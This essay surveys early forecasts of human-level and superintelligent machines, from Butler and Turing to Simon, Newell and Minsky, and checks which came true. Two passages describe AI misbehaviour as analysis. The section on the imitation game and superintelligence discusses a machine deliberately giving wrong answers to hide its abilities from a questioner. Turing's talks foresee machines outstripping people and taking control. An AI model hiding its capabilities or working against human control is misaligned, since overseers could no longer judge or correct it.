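# Early Forecasts of Superintelligence and Estimates of Its Economic Value

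## Who was predicting machine superintelligence in the mid-twentieth century?

A superintelligence is an intellect far more capable than the best human minds at practically every kind of mental work. Between the late 1940s and the early 1970s, several founders of computing predicted that machines would match human intelligence, usually giving a date, and some expected machines to pass it soon afterwards.

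Five people are often cited for early predictions about machine intelligence. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who developed the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, proposed a test for machine thinking in 1950 and guessed that machines would do well at it by about the end of the century. Herbert Simon, a political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh who later won the Nobel prize in economics, turned to computers in the mid-1950s and made some of the boldest forecasts of the decade. Allen Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation (an institute that advised the US Air Force), worked with Simon and co-wrote the most famous of those forecasts. Marvin Minsky, a mathematician who helped found the artificial intelligence group at MIT, talked in the 1960s of solving the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. I. J. Good, a British statistician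 and Turing's wartime assistant in codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965 and tried to estimate what one would be worth.

### What exactly were they predicting?

People made three different claims about "thinking machines" in these years, and did not always keep them apart.

The most modest prediction is that a machine could pass for human in conversation. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought that settling "Can machines think?" by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, reduced this to answering questions over a teleprinter the way a human would.

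A human-level machine can do the intellectual work an ordinary adult can do. This ability could arrive before or after the ability to converse like a human. A program might pass for human in five minutes of typed chat and still be useless in an office, while a machine that could do the office work might lose the imitation game by multiplying ten-digit numbers too fast for a human.

Superintelligence is defined by comparison with the best human minds rather than the ordinary adult. Good's 1965 definition requires a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. He left open what it is made of and whether it is conscious, but he excluded companies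 and the scientific community. Although they manage tasks that no individual could, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs very fast. He doubted that superhuman intelligence is only a matter of speed, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight.

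A prediction of human-level machines needs a further argument to become a prediction of superintelligence. Vinge argued briefly that if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, they can surely build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. Good made a longer version of the argument. Either may be right, but the step to superintelligence could fail even if human-level machines arrived on schedule. So a forecaster could correctly predict when a machine would pass the conversation test and still be wrong about superintelligence.

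### Butler and von Neumann

The idea that machines might overtake people predates the computer. Samuel Butler, an English author who spent five years in New Zealand as a young man, read Darwin's *Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived there in 1859, according to Taylor and Dorin. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, published under the name Cellarius in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863, applied Darwin's theory to machinery. Butler traced a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and observed that machines had developed much faster than plants or animals. In his account, machines were selected for their usefulness to people, much as living things are shaped by natural selection.

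Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected people to become to machines what dogs and horses are to people, and thought they would probably live quite well, because the machines would need them for feeding, repairs and reproduction. His only indication of timing was "in the course of ages". He closed by calling for the destruction of every machine. He wrote of a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for machines what intellect had done for the human race, which is a vaguer idea than superintelligence.

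Butler later reworked the letter into three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), about an imaginary country whose people have given up machinery. In the first of these, *The Book of the Machines*, a scholar of that country argues that machines may become conscious even though they have little consciousness now, since a mollusc has little too. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and notes that machines have made their great strides in the last thousand. He fears no existing machine, only the "extraordinary rapidity" with which they are turning into something else, and he expects no comparable advance in human powers. Twentieth-century forecasters had better numbers, but much of their reasoning also relied on comparing rates of change.

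Butler probably did not believe any of it. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and called the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at another book, which he refused to name. Turing took the idea more seriously. In a talk of about 1951, he told his audience to expect machines to take control at some stage, and referred them to *Erewhon*.

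The other forerunner people cite is John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician whose computer design most later machines followed. He died in February 1957. *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a long memorial article by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), contains one sentence on the matter. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The term comes from mathematics, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no single value, finite or infinite.

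People have inferred a lot from that sentence. Ulam does not date the conversation, and since he had known von Neumann for twenty-five years, it could have taken place in the 1930s as easily as the 1950s. He does not make clear which of the two men used the word "singularity", and he does not mention thinking machines in the passage. The sentence appears among anecdotes about von Neumann's talk, right after a remark that people might one day lose interest in science. Ulam briefly mentions von Neumann's work on automata and his interest in the nervous system three pages later, and returns to them in a section on automata some thirty pages on, but he does not connect them with the conversation in either place. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that December that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes.

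Vinge, who did more than anyone to popularise the word in its present sense, quoted the passage and thought that von Neumann meant normal technical progress, not superhuman intellect. That seems right, given von Neumann's own writing. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for the business magazine *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) predicted a crisis that would deepen between then and 1980. He reasoned that because human reaction times are more or less fixed, faster technology mostly enlarges the area an operation covers without shortening the time it takes, and the earth has only so much area. His chief example was nuclear war. Ulam thought that von Neumann had foreseen the approach of the Second World War with amazing accuracy but had wrongly predicted a calamity soon after it.

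### What a computer could do

Around 1950 a computer filled a room and did arithmetic. Ferranti, a Manchester engineering firm, delivered its Mark 1 to Manchester University on 12 February 1951, and Our Computer Heritage counts it as the first commercially available computer to reach a customer. Turing, who had moved to Manchester by then, used it. Each instruction took about 1.2 milliseconds, according to the University of Manchester's *Mark 1 Story*. According to a 1951 report, which The Engineer reprinted in *The world's first general purpose computer*, the machine could multiply 600 pairs of ten-digit numbers in two seconds, a normal day's work for someone with a desk calculator. Assuming an eight-hour day, the machine was about 14,000 times as fast as the person. Ferranti sold about nine of them by 1957, according to the Computer History Museum's *Ferranti Computers*.

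IBM's 704, a machine of the mid-1950s, cost $2 million and weighed over 30,000 pounds, and 123 customers took one, according to the Computer History Museum. The 7090, two models later, reached its first customer in December 1959 and sold for about $2.9 million. IBM put its speed at roughly 208,000 additions or 36,000 multiplications a second. The Ferranti machine managed 300 multiplications a second, so speed had increased about 120-fold in under nine years, doubling roughly every fifteen months. Two machines from two makers are thin evidence for a trend, but anyone who had worked with both would have found it hard not to extrapolate.

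Few people had direct access to a mainframe computer. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (1961) surveyed American computers and found that Bank of America was paying $9,900 a month for a basic IBM 702 and another $15,475 for additional equipment. Ordinary users of an IBM 7090 handed their jobs to an operator and waited hours or days for the results, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 7090 Data Processing System*.

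Memory was even more limited. The 7090 held 32,768 words of 36 bits each, about 147 kilobytes. Good estimated that the human cortex had ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that receive signals). At one bit per dendrite, that is a trillion bits, of which a 7090 could have stored about a millionth. The Computer History Museum estimates that a $1,000 home computer of 2022 runs about 500,000 times faster than the IBM 709, the $2.6 million machine that the 7090 replaced.

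### Four programs

Speed alone would probably not have persuaded many people that machines could be intelligent. Good recalled that when Turing wrote his paper, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible, and speakers at computing symposia often said that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. By 1962 he thought this remark was becoming less convincing, and four programs help to explain why.

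Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. A program could in principle generate every valid formula until the right one appeared, but that would take far too long. The Logic Theorist instead worked backwards from the theorem, searched for an axiom or an earlier result that would yield it, and used rules of thumb to keep the search small. It found proofs for 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter.

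Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as how many pieces each side had left. When a position's score disagreed with the result of looking further ahead, the program adjusted the weights. Samuel reported in 1959 that eight to ten hours of play were enough for the program to play better than he could. This result is difficult to reconcile with the symposium remark, since Samuel could hardly have told the machine how to play better than he did.

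Herbert Gelernter, also at IBM, built a program around 1959 that proved theorems in school geometry. It too worked backwards from the goal, and like human students, it checked each intermediate step against a diagram and dropped any that was plainly false in the figure. The program is usually credited with a famous proof that a triangle AOB with OA equal to OB has equal base angles. The standard schoolroom proof draws an extra line down the middle. The machine's proof instead compares the triangle with its own mirror image, BOA. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. Good cited this proof as better than the programmers would have thought of, though he did not say which program he meant. Pappus of Alexandria had already used the same proof in antiquity.

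The perceptron came from a different tradition. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a machine that learned to recognise patterns roughly as a network of nerve cells might. Signals from a grid of light sensors passed through weighted connections to an output unit that answered yes or no. After a wrong answer, the machine adjusted the weights a little. In a 1958 demonstration, Rosenblatt's group simulated the machine on an IBM 704, and after about fifty tries it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Good suspected that programming alone might not be enough, and that an intelligent machine might need a partly random network of this sort, which people would train much as they train a baby.

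None of the four systems could do another's task. The checkers program, for example, could not prove theorems. Good admitted that programs had not yet produced much original thought, but he was impressed, as the others presumably were, by how quickly the work was speeding up. He attributed this to better machines and even more to better programming methods.

### Two questions

All five men gave some sort of answer about when the machine would come, but they meant different machines. Turing gave a date for performance in the imitation game. Simon and Newell predicted particular feats, including a chess championship. Good's date was for an ultraintelligent machine, so his forecast bears most directly on superintelligence.

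Hardly anyone asked what a superintelligent machine would be worth. In 1962 Good guessed at the cost of building one and remarked that it would be "cheap at the price". In 1965 he tried to quantify this, using the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world as his unit.

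## What did Turing predict, and was he right?

Turing made several forecasts between 1950 and 1952, for different tasks and dates, though people usually remember him for predicting that a machine would pass his test by the year 2000. Some of the forecasts came true late, at least one failed, and one may turn out to have been too pessimistic.

### Two forecasts from 1950

Turing made two dated forecasts in his 1950 paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*. In one, he said he believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer with a billion binary digits of storage (125 megabytes) to play the imitation game well. By "well" he meant that after five minutes of questions, an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the person.

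Turing predicted that by about 2000 questioners would be right in no more than 70 per cent of games, so the machine would win at least three in ten. Questioners guessing at random would be right half the time. The 70 per cent figure was a forecast of programmers' progress, not his standard for passing the test. He began the paper with a version of the game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether questioners would go wrong as often when a machine took the man's place. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to the paper, argues that the machine's success rate should be judged against the man's. For example, if questioners catch the man in 60 per cent of games, a machine passes if they catch it in no more than 60 per cent.

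Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, but he also predicted that by the end of the century, language and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This change and a machine doing well at the game could each happen without the other.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He described two of his analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief", and said that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, thought Turing meant the paper largely as propaganda, and remembered him reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Still, Turing did base his fifty-year forecast partly on arithmetic.

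### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing thought the hardware was the easy part. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from ten billion binary digits to a million billion, and he favored the lower figures. He supposed that most of it held visual impressions and that the higher kinds of thinking used very little, so a billion digits ought to be enough for the game. (The eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held two billion by his count.) The Manchester computer could store about 165,000, so he needed a machine with some 6,000 times as much storage, but he thought ten million digits was already practicable. He doubted that computers needed to be faster, because the parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

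The remaining task was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would write about 1.1 billion digits in fifty years if they worked every day, or 900 million if they worked 300 days a year. Either total would roughly fill the store and take 3,000 person-years of work.

Turing's calculation assumed that none of the programmers' work would be thrown away, which was a demanding condition. Maurice Wilkes, who ran the Cambridge computer, said on the radio in 1951 that finding mistakes took much of the time needed to put a new problem on the machine. The calculation also assumed that the sixty programmers would know what to write, but nobody in 1950 could have written down the rules of ordinary conversation at any speed.

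Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed building a child's mind instead of an adult's. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Programmers who imitate an adult mind directly have to write out the results of all three by hand. But a child's brain might be something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, programmers need only write the small mechanism, and teaching can supply the rest. He guessed that the teaching would take about as much work as educating a human child, which is far less than 3,000 person-years.

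Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change its structure and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it should be quicker than evolution because an experimenter who can find the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

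Turing wanted to teach the machine partly through rewards and punishments, but he argued that a pupil who gets no other signals cannot take in more information than the number of rewards and punishments it receives. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So the teacher also needed a symbolic language for giving the machine orders. Turing had done some experiments himself and taught a machine a few things, though he said his method was too unorthodox for the work to count as a success.

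The child machine was probably Turing's best idea about how to build such a machine. Engineers today write a fairly short training program instead of writing out what a language model knows. The program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model as the model works through enormous amounts of text, and engineers usually refine the result with rewards. The comparison with schooling is loose, because no child reads that much. But Turing also expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was happening inside the pupil, and the people who train these models complain of much the same thing.

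Turing's storage figure was less accurate. His biographer Andrew Hodges remarked in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* that it now seems "ridiculously low", and that miniaturisation has gone far beyond what Turing imagined. Hodges gives the figure as ten billion digits, but that was Turing's lower estimate for the whole brain. For the game, Turing wanted a billion. The largest language models take up trillions of binary digits, thousands of times his allowance, though a much smaller program might conceivably be enough. Turing seems to have underestimated both how much storage a machine would need and how cheap storage would become, and these errors have opposite effects on the predicted date.

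### Turing on the radio

Turing repeated his forecast on the BBC on 15 May 1951, in a series of talks by five computing pioneers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) quotes him as thinking it "probable" that by the end of the century a programmed machine could answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was answering. This is a bolder claim than the one in *Mind*, because guessing is not extremely difficult for a questioner who is right 70 per cent of the time.

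The physicist Douglas Hartree had opened the series by telling listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing agreed that a machine can only do what people order it to do, but he saw no reason to think people know what the consequences of their orders will be. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, he also said in this talk that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?"

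Turing tried to answer that question in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, another talk of about the same time, which he wrote for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. Once machines had started to think, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He expected them to take control at some stage. He added that intellectuals who feared losing their jobs were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up.

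Turing gave no date in the talk, so the forecast cannot be late. It could still be wrong if thinking machines arrived and then stayed at roughly our level for a long time. In *Mind* he had hinted at how they might get further. He compared most minds to a lump of nuclear fuel too small to sustain a chain reaction, because each idea they receive produces, on average, less than one new idea. A few minds are above the critical size, so that one idea sets off a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical", but did not answer. Good later gave a much fuller argument.

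Turing's most cautious forecast came in January 1952, in the BBC debate *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). The other speakers were the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and Max Newman, the mathematician who had started the Manchester computer project. Under the rules they discussed, the judge could ask anything, but the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man.

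Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who studied the scripts, quotes the key exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Asked when a machine would stand any chance with "no questions barred" (Newman's phrase), Turing replied "at least 100 years", which would be 2052 at the earliest. Proudfoot concludes that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the beginning of this century.

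I think Turing's fifty-year forecast in *Mind* is compatible with his hundred-year forecast of January 1952. In *Mind* he claimed only that a machine would fool an average questioner some of the time in a five-minute game, which a machine could do long before it could survive an unlimited interrogation. His talk of May 1951 is harder to reconcile with the later forecast, because he said it would be "extremely difficult to guess" by 2000 whether a man or a machine was answering, and that sounds very much like passing. Either he had an easier test in mind in May, or he had become more cautious by January.

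### What happened by 2000, and after

No machine played the game well enough by 2000 for anyone to say Turing's forecast had come true. A page of the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook that mentions events of 2008 still expresses doubt that there had been any real progress towards artificial intelligence.

In 2014 a program posing as Eugene Goostman, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, won an imitation contest, and many news reports announced that it had passed the Turing test. Proudfoot dismissed this as hype. The disguise gave the program an excuse for clumsy English and gaps in its knowledge, but Turing's allowance for tricks would cover a machine that pretended to be a foreigner. The scoring is a better reason for doubt. If the pass mark is 70 per cent correct identifications, a program that fools three judges in ten passes, but Turing's test compared the machine's success with that of a man pretending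 to be a woman. A program that fooled three in ten would have fulfilled his forecast for 2000, fourteen years late, without necessarily passing his test.

Large language models have done better than earlier programs. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, reported their trial of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). Their *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported a three-party trial, in which the questioner compares a person with a machine, as Turing described. Both titles claim more than was needed for Turing's forecast to be right.

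A replication in Finland has since reached a similar result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes 36 games with a language model that the researchers had expected to struggle with Finnish language and culture. Judges were right in 17 games (47 per cent), wrong in 16 and undecided in three. This was close to chance and met the standard for a pass that the researchers had set in advance.

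The sample is only 36 games, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the judges' success rate, about 32 to 63 per cent, is entirely below Turing's 70 per cent. Judges also gave 178 assessments during the games. They were undecided in 24 per cent of these, against 8 per cent at the end, but their accuracy barely improved. When they chose a side, they were right 49 per cent of the time during the games and 52 per cent at the end.

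A score like this can mean that the machine is good or that the judges are poor. Researchers can check by testing the same judges on a crude program such as ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. If the judges easily identify ELIZA as a machine but struggle to identify a language model, that is evidence that the model is good at imitating people.

So Turing's main forecast came true about a quarter of a century late. He allowed fifty years, and it took nearly seventy-five.

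Turing's forecast about language had not come true by the date he set. When he spoke on the radio in 1951, a reviewer in the BBC's magazine *The Listener* objected that the whole idea was based on a misuse of words. Copeland wrote in 2004 that the debate over the Turing test still raged. People now casually say that a chatbot is thinking, but anyone who seriously claims that machines think should probably still expect an argument.

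Turing's hundred-year forecast runs until 2052, and it may have been too pessimistic. A machine that ordinary judges cannot tell from a person surely stands some chance in a longer examination. A fair trial would need expert questioners with no time limit, and a short game with ordinary judges does not show how well those experts would do.

### Does a pass say anything about superintelligence?

Turing offered the imitation game as a criterion for thinking, and Copeland stresses that this is not a definition. Doing well may be enough to show that a machine thinks, but a thinking machine could still lose by multiplying too fast. Turing similarly noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

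Some critics deny that doing well in Turing's test is enough to show that a machine thinks. In 1956 the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy imagined a machine that would pass by looking up its answers in a gigantic dictionary, which held a suitable reply to every possible conversation. Few people would call that thinking. Copeland replies that nobody could store or search such a dictionary in the real world, and that Turing only needed his criterion to work there. This seems a good reply to the case of a literal dictionary, but it does not settle how much of a language model's conversation involves thinking.

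For superintelligence the difficulty is different, because the game gives a machine a reason to hide what it can do. In Turing's sample dialogue, the questioner asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds the machine answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing explained elsewhere in the paper that a well-programmed machine would make such mistakes deliberately. A machine that could outthink any living mathematician would have to hide that ability to win, so its score would look the same as that of a machine that was only good at casual conversation.

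Turing's argument that machines would overtake people rested on what machines could learn from experience and from each other, not on the imitation game. A questioner at a keyboard cannot find out much about such learning in five minutes.

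## What did Simon, Newell and Minsky predict, and which predictions came true?

Simon and Newell made four predictions about computers in 1957, and none came true within the ten years they allowed. Computers fulfilled the chess prediction about forty years later, and arguably the mathematics one too. Whether the predictions about music and psychology have come true depends on how you read them. Simon and Minsky also predicted more broadly that machines would do any human work or nearly any kind of thinking, and those predictions did not come true on time either.

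| Forecast | Due | Met | How clear was the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion (1957) | 1967 | 1997 | Clear, apart from the official title |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem (1957) | 1967 | 1996, on a generous reading | "Discover" and "important" are vague |
| Critics find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music (1957) | 1967 | 1997, if blind listeners count as critics | Vague |
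| Most psychological theories are programs, or statements about programs (1957) | 1967 | Partly, by the 1980s | Loose |
| Machines can do any work a man can do (Simon, 1960) | 1980 | No | Clear |
| Artificial intelligence is "substantially solved" (Minsky, 1967) | 1990s | Not by then | Vague |
| A machine has average human intelligence (attributed to Minsky, 1970) | 1973 to 1978 | No | Fairly clear, but Minsky denied saying it |

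### The Pittsburgh talk

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a talk that he and Newell had worked out together at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research uses mathematics to plan things like production schedules. Simon and Newell published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

Simon and Newell began with the limits of operations research. They called a problem "well-structured" if people could state it in numbers and solve it with a known, practicable method of calculation. But an executive drafting a sick-leave policy needs words rather than numbers, and there is no formula for a good school system. Simon and Newell called these problems "ill-structured" and thought that most executive decisions were closer to this type. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a blog post that reprints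 much of the talk, includes their remark that operations research had more to do with the factory manager than with the vice-president.

People solve ill-structured problems with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but aren't guaranteed to work. Simon and Newell argued that computers could now use heuristics too. Their main evidence was their own program, the Logic Theorist. They also mentioned a program by Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen that learned to tell the letters A and O apart, a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and one that played a decent game of checkers. They admitted that there were still very few successful examples.

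Simon then gave the four predictions and told the audience that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He expected the range of problems they could handle to grow until it matched that of the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no date for this forecast of a human-level machine.

The weak point in the argument is its definition of "ill-structured." Simon and Newell called a problem ill-structured if it involved words or symbols instead of numbers, if its goal was vague, or if no practical method of calculation existed. The Logic Theorist worked with symbols and had no guaranteed method, but its goal was exact, because a string of symbols either proves the theorem or doesn't. So the program was good evidence that computers could search cleverly for something well defined, but hardly any evidence that they could write a sick-leave policy. The philosopher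 Hubert Dreyfus later attacked the predictions at length.

The first published objection came from Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, where Newell also worked. In a *Letter to the Editor*, Bellman (1958) advised forecasters to follow a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. Presumably he meant that anyone who says machines will never do something can be proved wrong at any time, while anyone who says they will can always ask for more time. Simon and Newell could not do so because they had named a date. Bellman also objected to their vocabulary. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote him as calling it irresponsible to use words like "think" about machines without carefully defining them.

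In their *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell summed up the charges against them as incorrectness, irresponsibility and sensationalism, and answered each in turn. They said they had given no special explanation of their vocabulary because they meant by the words "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

### Chess

Many early researchers thought chess tested general intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who collected old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a 1983 account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck of young scientists who believed that the essence of playing great chess was the core of human intellectual behaviour. Feigenbaum and McCorduck added that somebody should have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

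Chess programs were still far from the championship when the ten years ran out. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Brad Darrach (1970) wrote that the chess program Mac Hack could outplay some gifted amateurs. He expected it to beat the masters in four or five years, but that forecast also failed.

The program that finally beat the world chess champion began on Simon's own campus. One of its developers told Scientific American that he and other graduate students at Carnegie Mellon (formerly the Carnegie Institute) built a chess machine called Deep Thought as a side project before IBM approached them. Its IBM successor, Deep Blue, played the champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It won the first game but lost the match 4–2, according to Horgan's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Deep Blue won the rematch on 11 May 1997, according to Hoekenga's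 *Mind over Machine*.

Deep Blue's win came almost thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. People also argued about whether it made Deep Blue "the world's chess champion", though this is a quibble. In an online discussion that October, Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, doubted that Deep Blue would have survived the preliminary rounds of a real championship, because IBM had tuned it to beat one player, Garry Kasparov. But nobody was going to enter a computer in those rounds, and Simon had made an exception in case the rules barred it. The doubt stopped mattering when later programs could beat any human player. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a program that ran on an ordinary computer.

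The way computers came to win at chess is a bigger problem for Simon's prediction than the date. He and Newell thought that people play chess by looking at a few good possibilities, and expected programs to do the same. Their 1958 chess program used goals such as king safety and control of the centre to pick out moves worth examining. Simon and Munakata (1997) reported in *AI Lessons* that Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes it had for an average move. They also noted that IBM avoided speaking of AI and talked almost entirely about its parallel processor. The IBM 7090 of 1959 would have needed a whole day just to do one addition for each of those 18 billion positions.

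Deep Blue used heuristics to score the positions it reached, and its programmers drew on grandmasters' advice to write the scoring rules. But most of its strength came from hardware that nobody had in 1957, and it could only play chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero came nearer to what Simon and Newell wanted, because it examined only about 80,000 positions a second, less than a thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. It learned which positions to examine by playing against itself, and it stored what it learned in a neural network, so it descends more from Samuel's checkers player and Rosenblatt's perceptron than from the Logic Theorist.

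### Theorems

The second prediction required a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem. The Logic Theorist had only proved theorems that were already in a book. Newell and Simon nevertheless named it a co-author of a paper they sent to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected the paper, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1850s. Appel and Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent over a thousand hours confirming that none of those arrangements could occur in a smallest map needing five colours, so no map needs five.

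The four color theorem was important, but people came up with both the statement and the proof strategy, and the computer did the checking. Some mathematicians also distrusted a proof that nobody could go through by hand. In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier addressed this concern by rewriting the proof in a formal language so that a small, well-tested program could verify every step.

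The Robbins problem fits the prediction better. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "true" and "false". The question interested the logician Alfred Tarski, but neither he nor anyone else could answer it. In October 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after searching for about eight days. The proof was short enough for people to check, and they confirmed it.

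McCune gave the computer the Robbins problem, but no person had found the proof. The prediction came true 29 years late if you count a well-known puzzle as important and don't require the computer to come up with the statement too. Most mathematicians would probably have said that the problem was interesting but did not matter much to the rest of mathematics.

More recent systems have gone further. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic scorer keeps the best versions. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Anyone can check the result by multiplying out the algebra.

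In January 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and of Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, reported a solution to problem 728 in a catalogue of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a formal language like the one Gonthier used, so a program could check every step. But such a program cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question Erdős intended. He had worded this one loosely, so people had to decide which version he meant.

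Companies announced larger results later in 2026. A reader can sort these by whether the proof has passed a proof checker and whether outside specialists agree that it proves the right statement. Many results meet neither condition when announced, and a few of those will probably turn out to be wrong.

### Music

When Simon predicted that within ten years critics would accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value", the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the style of the Renaissance composer Palestrina. Its programmers, Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson, had it generate notes at random and discard those that broke the rules of counterpoint. A "competent judge" had told Simon that the result was aesthetically interesting, which may be why he thought this prediction safe.

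It is hard to say when the prediction about computer-composed music came true. In the 1980s the composer David Cope began work on a program that broke a composer's works into fragments and recombined them into new music in the same style. At the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience heard a piece by Bach, one by Cope's program, and one that a professor, Steve Larson, had written in Bach's style. The audience thought the program's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer.

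The prediction had come true by then if the blind judgment of an interested audience is enough. But the listeners were not critics, and they were trying to identify the composer, not judge the music's value. Much of that value also belonged to Bach, since the program had built its piece out of his. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) acknowledged that computers were writing music but said that nobody was listening to it. This is out of date, because The Velvet Sundown, a band whose songs came from an AI generator, had over a million monthly listeners on Spotify in the summer of 2025. Popularity does not settle what critics think, though. Critics who know that a machine wrote a piece disagree about whether that matters, and there is no clear date when most of them accepted such music as valuable.

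### Psychology

People usually shorten the fourth prediction to "most theories in psychology will be computer programs". The full version, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein give, also allows "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", which makes the prediction much easier to fulfill.

Simon held that a program that simulates human thinking is literally a theory of that thinking, just as a set of equations can be a theory in physics. On this view, a psychologist tests the theory by running the program and comparing its steps with what people do and say when they solve the same problem.

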